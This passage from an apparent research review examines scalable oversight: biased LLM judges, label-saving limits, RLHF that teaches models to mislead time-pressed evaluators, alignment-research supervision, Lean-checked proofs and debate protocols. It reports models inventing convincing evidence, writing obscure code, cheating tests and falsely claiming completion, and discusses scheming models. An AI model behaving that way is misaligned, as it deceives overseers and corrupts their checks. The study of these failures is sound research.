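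A verifier's verdicts add information that the model's output lacks. Running a piece of code, for example, shows whether it works even if the model that wrote it could not predict the result. In an experiment in *Mind the Gap*, training on self-generated answers did not reduce their variety when the filter used the true answers and so made no mistakes. Model collapse is therefore a strong objection to loops that train on unchecked output in place of real data, but a weak one to loops with a reliable verifier. Variety can still fall if the verifier makes mistakes.

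### Judges that share the model's blind spots

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another language model as the judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers use these verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic data. The model then learns the judge's biases. If a judge prefers long answers, training will make the model's answers longer whether or not they get better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists other systematic errors, such as sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the order of the answers. It reports that most systems still treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

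Judges are also known to favour their own answers. Using a different model as the judge seems an obvious solution, but the two may have similar knowledge and similar gaps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, *c*(observed), with how often this would happen if their errors were independent, *c*(expected):

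*κ* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) / (1 − *c*(expected))

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 94 per cent, *κ* is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Both models are then wrong on 7 per cent of questions, so one model checking the other would miss seven-tenths of its errors, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement and to account for the probability a model gives to each answer.

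The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because more accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

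Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, adding more judges will help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. The study covers models only up to early 2025, so the overlap may be different among current models.

Statistical correction can remove some of a judge's bias. In one set of ranking experiments, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a given share of the best items for less money with a corrected cheap judge than with a leading model, though the leading model could find all of them for about 42 cents. But measuring the bias requires examples labelled by people, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). It adds that comparing two models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that works for the first may not work for the second.

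Even critics of model judges find it hard to do without them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need checks that follow fixed rules. Yet human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper describes this as a real weakness.

### How many ground-truth labels can a judge replace?

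A loop also needs to confirm that each new version is better than the last. If the new version has become more capable than its judge, the judge's scores can be badly misleading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that such scores can even reverse a ranking.

A judge that marks answers correct when they match its own can score a better model below a worse one, because the better model shares fewer of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, so it shares the judge's errors on the other 15 and scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 and 15 more right, so it shares only 5 errors and scores 85.

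High accuracy does not prevent this. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers, which were 84 per cent accurate, to mark a better model and artificially improved versions of it, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. In another test, a judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time but erred at random ranked real models almost perfectly.

To correct a judge's bias, an evaluator can obtain ground-truth labels for a small random sample. The judge scores a large number of answers, and the evaluator adjusts the average by the judge's error on the sample:

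estimate = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score) on the labelled sample

The estimate is then right on average, and the large number of cheap scores can make it more precise. The theorem limits how much more precise. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are truly correct, and let *a* be the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If

0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*

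then even an unlimited supply of judge scores is worth no more than doubling the number of ground-truth labels. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels.

The theorem assumes that scores are binary, either right or wrong, and that the evaluator picks the labelled answers at random. The method must be unbiased and use no knowledge of which questions the judge handles well. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the correction method described here.

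The example of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time shows why the limit is a half. The variance of a single score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so measuring the model's accuracy to within a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 labels. In the best case, a judge that is also right 90 per cent of the time flags all 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 and, by mistake, 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are all correct and add no uncertainty. The 200 it flags are half right and half wrong, so each has a variance of 0.25. Averaged over all the answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the same precision now takes 500 labels. That is 44 per cent fewer, and the reduction approaches half as the model's error rate approaches zero.

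No judge that meets the condition can do better. Let *e* be the model's error rate. An evaluator who sees only the judge's verdict can accept it, reverse it, or ignore it and call every answer right or every answer wrong. Since the judge errs at least as often as the model, none of these rules beats calling every answer right, which is wrong with probability *e*. Now let *c* be the probability that an answer is right, given the verdict. The remaining variance is *c*(1 − *c*), and the probability that the best guess is wrong is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*. The larger of the two is at least a half, so the remaining variance is at least half the probability of a wrong guess, which makes it at least *e*/2 on average. The variance before the verdict was *e*(1 − *e*), which is less than *e*, so the judge has removed less than half of it.

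Actual savings were usually smaller. In the main experiments on two standard benchmarks, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. If the new model gets everything right that the judge does, as in the reversed-ranking example, the judge can save at most a ninth of the labels.

A judge can get around the limit if checking is much easier than doing the task, because it can then make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that made half as many could save up to three-quarters of the labels. An evaluator could also get around the limit by choosing which answers to label. In the example, labelling only flagged answers would give the same precision with 100 labels, but the evaluator would first have to know that the judge had missed nothing.

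The theorem limits how much the work of measuring a model can be reduced, but it doesn't limit how good the model can become. The number of labels needed doesn't grow with the amount of training, and 500 per version is modest. Making sure the labels are correct is harder, since expert-written answer keys for difficult questions often contain errors. The same mathematics applies to human labelers, so labels from a crowd that is less accurate than the model can't replace many labels from someone who knows the answers.

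### Where human judgement goes

Yang, Fu and colleagues argue that human intent remains essential even as people do less of the work. They describe five levels, starting at L0, where people judge each answer. At L1 people build an evaluator that many answers can share, and at L2 the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At L3 the system also generates its own tasks and environments. L4 is an idealised loop in which the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. People still supply the objectives, initial data, tools, safety limits and independent audits, but their judgement moves from individual answers into the system that produces and scores them.

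This claim accurately describes systems such as DataMaster and Autodata, but as a general principle it is close to true by definition. Somebody has to start any loop, so some human choice will always lie behind it. The claim leaves open whether that choice still has the intended effect after many rounds.

Moving a judgement into an evaluator also changes the judgement. Unlike someone labelling an answer, someone writing a scoring rule has to anticipate answers that nobody has seen yet. For example, Autodata's rule for accepting computer science questions did not work for law, and the researchers replaced it only because they noticed the problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that a model, its evaluator and its source of tasks may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stays flat or falls.

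Little has been published about loops that run without human oversight. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, people still audit the results in nearly all the work it surveyed, and systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" are rare. Companies may have gone further in unpublished work. The survey also divides the problem of choosing research directions into checking whether an idea works and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers could make the first part easier, but they can't help with the second because a verifier needs a criterion before it can check anything.

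### Tying synthetic tasks to human sources

One way to keep a loop connected to human knowledge is to build its tasks from documents that professionals already rely on. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for finance, law, medicine and energy. The system deliberately creates a gap between generation and verification. An analyst has to find the relevant evidence among many documents and interpret it, but checking the conclusion is much easier once that evidence is available.

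One task is to decide whether a 33 per cent rise in SouthState's allowance for bad loans over six months means that its loans had become riskier. The company's filings show that total lending grew by 39 per cent over the same period, so the allowance fell from 1.37 to 1.31 per cent of loans. The reference answer is that the increase alone doesn't show greater risk.

The system produces a task in five steps:

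1. An agent finds a possible analysis in the sources and quotes the evidence for it.
2. Another agent checks the evidence and writes a reference analysis, while a program confirms the quotations and the arithmetic.
3. A separate agent receives the evidence without the conclusions and works them out for itself.
4. A further agent compares the two analyses and goes back to the evidence, because both could rest on the same false premise.
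5. Only then does an agent write the question, along with a list of what a correct answer must include and which errors make it fail.

Independent reproduction exposed faults in 5.9 per cent of the candidate tasks in finance and 16.2 per cent of those in law. Two people with backgrounds in finance then reviewed 186 finished tasks and found that 12 (6.5 per cent) needed substantial changes. Nine of the 12 had unfair scoring. The sources showed what a company had reported, but not which alternative answers a fair marker should accept.

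Chen, Lyu and colleagues also trained a model with 27 billion parameters on successful solutions to 400 finance tasks. It passed 5 of 75 held-out tasks (6.7 per cent) before training and 16 (21.3 per cent) afterwards. Its score on the public Finance Agent Benchmark rose from 29.6 to 51.9 per cent. The second result is more convincing because other people wrote that benchmark, although VADE had borrowed its categories and tools. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the work of building the tasks and was also one of the two main judges, so errors it tends to miss could affect both the tasks and the grading. On 60 answers that people also graded, the judges agreed with them on 96.7 per cent of individual items.

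*Programming with Data* also starts from human documents, but uses them to trace a model's failures back to its training data. From 117,000 textbook-grade documents in 16 subjects, the system extracts chains of reasoning, then breaks these into concepts and the relations between them. It writes test questions from the chains and training examples from the concepts and relations. When the model fails a question, the system classifies the failure as either missing knowledge or an inability to combine knowledge the model already has, then writes new training examples to fix it.

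Each round of repairs improved every model tested, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. After one round, the largest model scored higher than GPT-5.4 when averaged across the 16 subjects. But that comparison heavily favours the trained model, because its training material came from the same extracted knowledge as the questions, and its failures on the test had guided the repairs. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same, which suggests the training did no broad harm but doesn't show that the gains carry over to tests built from other sources.

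Using one body of extracted knowledge for both training and testing can also hide errors, even when the sources are good. If the system misreads a textbook and extracts a false chain of reasoning, the error can enter both the training material and the test, and a model that learns it will score higher. Finding the error would take a fresh check against the original documents, like VADE's independent reproduction, or a test that somebody else wrote.

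## What happens to human checking when the model is better than the checker?

A fresh human check helps only if the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can outpace its checkers by producing more than they have time to read or work that is too difficult for them to follow. Training can also shape its output to please them. Hiring more checkers helps with volume, and a random sample is enough if the developer only wants to know the error rate, but neither helps with work the checkers can't follow. Output shaped to please them is the hardest problem to notice, because they may read all of it, feel they understand it and still approve more errors than before.

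### Checking work you could not have produced

Checking a piece of work can take much less skill than producing it. Someone who couldn't write a national railway timetable can still confirm that no two trains are due at the same platform at the same time, because a clash is visible in the timetable itself.

The same check doesn't show whether the trains run when passengers need them. The checker would have to know nearly as much as the planner to judge that. Human checking generally fails in this way when the checker can't recognise any sign of a fault, or when the checks cover only part of what matters.

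Errors may also become harder to recognise as the model that wrote the program becomes more capable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests. Language models serving as readers easily recognised the faulty programs of a small model (1.5 billion parameters), but did only modestly better than chance on those of two frontier models. The result applies to human readers only by analogy.

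### When approval becomes the target

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and a reviewer approves every right answer and catches 90 per cent of the errors. The developer then trains the model on those approvals, and the model's remaining errors shift to kinds that the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the time.

| Share of all answers | Before training | After training |
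|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong and approved | 2% | 16% |
| Wrong and rejected | 18% | 4% |
| Total approved | 82% | 96% |
| Errors among approved answers | 2.4% | 16.7% |

Approval has risen by 14 points, but the model is no more accurate than before. A developer who assumed that the reviewer still caught 90 per cent of errors would calculate from the approval rate of 0.96 that accuracy had reached 95.6 per cent, because 0.956 + 0.1 × 0.044 ≈ 0.96. Someone would have to recheck a sample of approved answers by a better method to discover the mistake. A sample of 100 would contain about 17 errors, compared with two or three before training.

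The example assumes that the model can't find the right answer to the questions it gets wrong. If it sometimes could, training would also push it towards right answers, but only weakly, because the reviewer approves all of those and 80 per cent of the subtle errors. Each round of filtering would multiply the odds of a right answer over a subtly wrong one by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

### An experiment on misled evaluators

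In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, to train two models of about 7 billion parameters, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. They had people judge each model's answers from before and after the training.

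For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Ground truth came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and from an average of 34 tests per programming problem.

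Training used automated substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
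|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They hadn't put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When the reward was based on true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled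 people far less often.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The code had cut the reading passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so their other changes must account for part of the difference.

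They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The original evaluators were misled, so the experiment still shows how badly people with little time can judge a persuasive wrong answer. But it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, because the reading model had almost no way to earn its reward by answering correctly. The approval example has the same limitation. Training on approval is most dangerous on questions where the model can find a convincing answer but not the correct one.

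### Later studies of human checkers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned the model, then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

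Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by copying the model. On the 192 questions where the model's own answer was wrong, they ended up right 72 times. The overall figures imply that they ended up wrong about 100 times on the 576 questions where it was right. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants worked out the answer by drawing contradictions out of the model or piecing together what it told them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

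Overruling a model on a two-choice question raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the checker wrongly overturns. The checker helps if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If a model is wrong 25 per cent of the time, checking improves its answers only when *c*, the share of errors corrected, is more than three times *f*, the share of right answers overturned. The participants corrected about 38 per cent of errors and overturned about 18 per cent of right answers, a ratio of only about two. If the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. A checker whose skill stays the same will therefore go from improving a model's answers to making them worse as the model gets better.

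Reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, though not overall. In a second study, participants read long answers from a model and researched the questions online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If the ratings were yes-or-no verdicts, reversing every one that an expert objected to would help only when the system was wrong more than about 19 per cent of the time. Experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases where the system was wrong and 17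 per cent of cases where it was right.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason for such misses. Its evaluators often skimmed answers or looked for keywords, and they tended to fill in gaps and explain away contradictions when an answer was fluent. Neither Recchia and colleagues' experiments nor *EduPanel* trained a model on its checkers' approval, so people may catch a smaller share of errors from a model trained that way.

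### Alignment research as a hard case

People's approval matters most where there is no other way to tell whether the work is right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this is the case for much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research, and each generation helps assess whether the next is safe. They conclude that even if no agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

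Bowkis and colleagues begin by distinguishing three kinds of task. Some, such as proving a theorem, have clear tests of success. Others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear test, but people still judge them well. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, for example, yet almost everyone can recognise one. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks also have no clear test, and human judgement of them is systematically wrong. The paper's main example is deciding what indirect evidence, such as a test of honesty, implies about how a more capable model will behave. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence because they can't safely test whether a dangerous model would do serious harm by giving it the chance.

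Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, as evidence that experts can share a mistaken judgement. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades. But the argument depends on alignment researchers' errors being both common and systematic, and the example doesn't show how often those researchers are wrong.

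The next premise is that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research. One reason is that a larger share of the errors will be convincing, as in the approval example. Another is that agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Agents may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and may eventually rely on concepts that people can't understand.

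Current models make serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that reviewers will do worse with AI research than with human research is therefore mostly a forecast.

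Even if every individual study is sound, people may combine the studies badly. Suppose a model is in fact scheming, and each of ten studies has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and that this would make every one of them miss it. The chance of ten false reassurances becomes

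0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

or about a hundred times higher. Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to share assumptions too, and reading each study carefully might not expose an assumption that the reviewers also hold.

The last premise is that there is no safe way to learn from failure. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments contradicted it. If an alignment assessment is too optimistic, however, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The argument depends heavily on this premise, since fallible judgement is tolerable in fields where being wrong for a while does little harm. The premise is strongest if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly, because milder forms of the same fault in weaker models would give developers some warning. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch,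 but warn that methods tested on these models may stop working on models that surpass people.

They see two remaining ways to train agents for such tasks, since human approval is an unreliable training signal. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but they could not directly measure whether it had. They could also use AI assistance to break a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of those would still be fuzzy, and somebody would have to combine the correlated answers.

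### Judging the process as well as the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can evaluate both a piece of work and the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine its equations or ask who wrote it and how, and most people could get much further with the second approach.

In the approval example, a reviewer can't tell from any single answer that errors among approved answers have become seven times as common. But a reviewer who knows that the model learned from earlier approvals has a reason to distrust the old catch rate. Evidence about how an answer was produced is often harder to get for AI systems than for people, though. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good grounds for believing that a colleague is trying to do good work, and may lack such grounds for a model.

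Carlsmith also divides alignment research by how easily people can evaluate it. Much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because people test it mainly by thinking about it, and researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental research first, then using the extra labour to develop and test ways of evaluating the rest. Companies will want to solve many of the same evaluation problems to automate other work, but their solutions may come too late or be too weak for the higher stakes in alignment.

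The two positions differ most over experimental work. Bowkis and colleagues find hard-to-supervise judgements there too, since somebody has to decide what a result on one model implies about a more capable one. A good record in ordinary science is less reassuring if it depended on later experiments correcting earlier mistakes. To gather evidence on this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results.

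### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics is different, because a program can check a proof that no person has read. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

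OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some, and that the mathematician Alex Townsend suspects people will find more errors.

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to *Xena's …and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI wrote in 11 days, has 13 million lines. No reviewer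 could read that many lines carefully, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Elegant prose also has no effect on the checker, which can verify steps that no person would follow.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about, as with the Erdős problems that Epoch AI stated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. If a faulty definition allowed only even values of *a* and *b* and odd values of *c*, the checker would accept a trivial proof, because two even numbers never add up to an odd one.

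Sometimes the code proves less than the paper does. Xena counted around 38 of 290 OpenAI results whose Lean code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume the check covered the main result.

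Comparing the statements may itself be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Xena considers the strongest evidence that the statement is right to be that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it isn't easier to prove than the intended theorem.

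Somebody also has to run the checker. Xena describes running out of memory on the Fermat proof and confirming that it compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and it could have others. Xena reports no reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail these checks, but notes that nobody has yet finished checking many of them.

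So proof checking greatly reduces what people have to judge, but it makes the remaining judgements more important. Lean's main library contains over 100,000 definitions, and a mistake in one can affect every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible and warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Alignment researchers have a more basic problem, because they have no agreed formal definition of a safe model to give a proof checker.

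## Can AI assistance make a weaker judge good enough?

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so a person who can't judge a model's answer alone needs another kind of help. A second AI model can point out faults, split the question into smaller ones or argue against the answer, while the person still makes the final decision. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find.

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether to replace its gas boilers with heat pumps. The model answers in 30 pages, calculating that the switch would cost $1.8 million and save $200,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in nine years. But on page 19 the model has used the summer price of electricity for the whole year. With the right prices, the switch would save $100,000 a year and take 18 years to pay for itself. A reviewer who knows little about heating has an hour to decide whether training should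 reward the answer, and would probably approve it.

### Written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a list of faults:

1. The reviewer gives the answer to a critic, which is a second model or another copy of the first.
2. The critic lists possible faults, with evidence for each. Here it objects that page 19 uses the summer price, although the tariff in the appendix is higher in winter.
3. The reviewer looks at page 19 and the appendix, which takes a few minutes.
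4. If the objection is correct and serious, the reviewer withholds the reward.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in model-written summaries and code. Some of the problems the critics reported did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise, so a critic does not automatically keep up with the model it checks.

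A critic that invents faults can be worse than no critic. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are bad. The critic finds a real fault in 16 of them and alleges a false one in 24 of the 80 good answers. A reviewer who believed every objection would make 28 mistakes, rejecting 24 good answers and approving 4 bad ones. Approving everything would produce only 20 mistakes. If the reviewer instead checks each objection, and correctly dismisses 18 of the false ones but wrongly dismisses 2 of the real ones, the total falls to 12 mistakes, with 6 good answers rejected and 6 bad ones approved.

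### Breaking the question into parts

A person who can't judge the whole answer may still be able to judge each part of it:

1. A model lists the smaller questions on which the decision depends, such as whether the answer has the right heat demand, energy prices and building costs.
2. It splits each of these again, until a person could answer every question in a few minutes. One of them might be "Does page 19 use the winter tariff for the winter months?"
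3. People answer these questions, or a model trained on their answers does so.
4. A person or a model combines the results, level by level, into a verdict on the whole answer.

The number of questions grows quickly. If every question splits into ten, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 questions at the bottom. Answering them at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours. Small errors also accumulate. If the verdict depends on 50 answers that are each right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 50 will be right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

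The list of questions can also leave something out. If nobody asks whether the hospital's roof can carry the heat pumps, the verdict may be wrong even if every answer is right.

### Debate

Debate avoids most of those 10,000 questions by letting an opponent choose which ones to examine:

1. One model argues that the hospital answer deserves a reward because its figures for demand, prices and costs are all correct.
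2. A second model, which wins if the reviewer rejects the answer, challenges the figure for prices.
3. The first model defends that figure with narrower claims, and the second challenges one of those.
4. After a few rounds they are arguing about one entry in the tariff table. The reviewer looks it up and declares a winner.
5. Training rewards the winning debater, and rewards the original answer only if its defender wins.

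The reviewer follows one path through the tree of questions, so with four levels of splitting, the opponent makes four choices and the reviewer makes one check. But the method depends on the opponent choosing the path that leads to the mistake.

Irving, who helped propose debate, describes it as a fast way to evaluate a computation too large to carry out in full, and sees amplification, a form of the splitting method, the same way. For either method to work, the full computation must be safe even when slightly disturbed, and training must produce a version of it. Systematic human bias can break the first condition, and then meeting the second doesn't help. Irving's example is safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people "love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes.

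### What the complexity result says

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei supported debate with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues explain the result in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026).

The result treats the human judge as a computer that can solve only problems in the class P, which are those whose solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. If a model supplies the answers, such a judge can already confirm some that it may be unable to find itself, such as the prime factors of a very large number.

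Debate extends this from one helpful statement to a series of claims and replies. Let *x* be the question, *y* the proposed answer and *v* the judge's rule for deciding who won. The debaters take turns to make arguments *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. For a suitable question, *y* is correct exactly when

∃*c*₁ ∀*c*₂ ∃*c*₃ … ∀*c*₂ₙ : *v*(*x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *c*₂ₙ) = true

In words, there is an opening argument such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further argument, and so on until the judge rules for *y*. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Similarly, a spectator who knows only the rules of a board game without draws can learn which side had the winning position by watching two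 perfect players and seeing who wins.

The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, so whoever has a winning argument finds it. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the dispute can end in a claim the judge can check. A dispute about the electricity tariff can end that way, but one about whether the hospital should value reliability over cost may not.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption. A debater might support a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. An opponent who challenged a step at random would find the error one time in a thousand. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving's partial answer is to use similar debaters, such as two copies of one model, and to let each see the other's context or reasoning so that neither can hide what it knows. But copies tend to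 share mistakes, and neither will challenge a false claim that both believe.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what developers would need before debate could reliably reward the right behaviour: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training will explore enough of the possible behaviours to find the good ones.

### Can the debaters learn to be right?

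Lechner and colleagues object that the complexity result describes a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. In practice, debaters have to learn this through training, which may never find a winning argument even if one exists. They also think a model's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned than the ability to solve harder computational problems.

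They therefore describe debate as a learning problem. In round *t*, the environment poses a question *xₜ*, and the first debater proposes an answer *ŷₜ*. The debaters exchange arguments and receive the judge's verdict. They never learn the true answer *yₜ*, but the theory counts their mistakes against it:

*M*(*T*) = number of rounds, out of *T*, in which *ŷₜ* ≠ *yₜ*

The verdict is a poor substitute for the true answer while the debaters are still learning. A debater might correctly propose 18 years for the heat pumps but lose because it cited an unconvincing table. The verdict doesn't show whether the debater should change its answer or find a better table.

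Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, debaters who try to defeat each other can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but they choose them to make the verdict informative rather than to win. The result weakens the case for competition as a general training method, but it doesn't solve the supervision problem, because the cooperating debaters both aim for true answers that their trainer can't see. A developer who could rely on models to do that would need much less oversight.

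Their other main result concerns fallible judges. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees a label after each prediction, suppose *k* of the labels are wrong. The number of mistakes can be kept to about

*k* + O(√(*kL*) + *L*)

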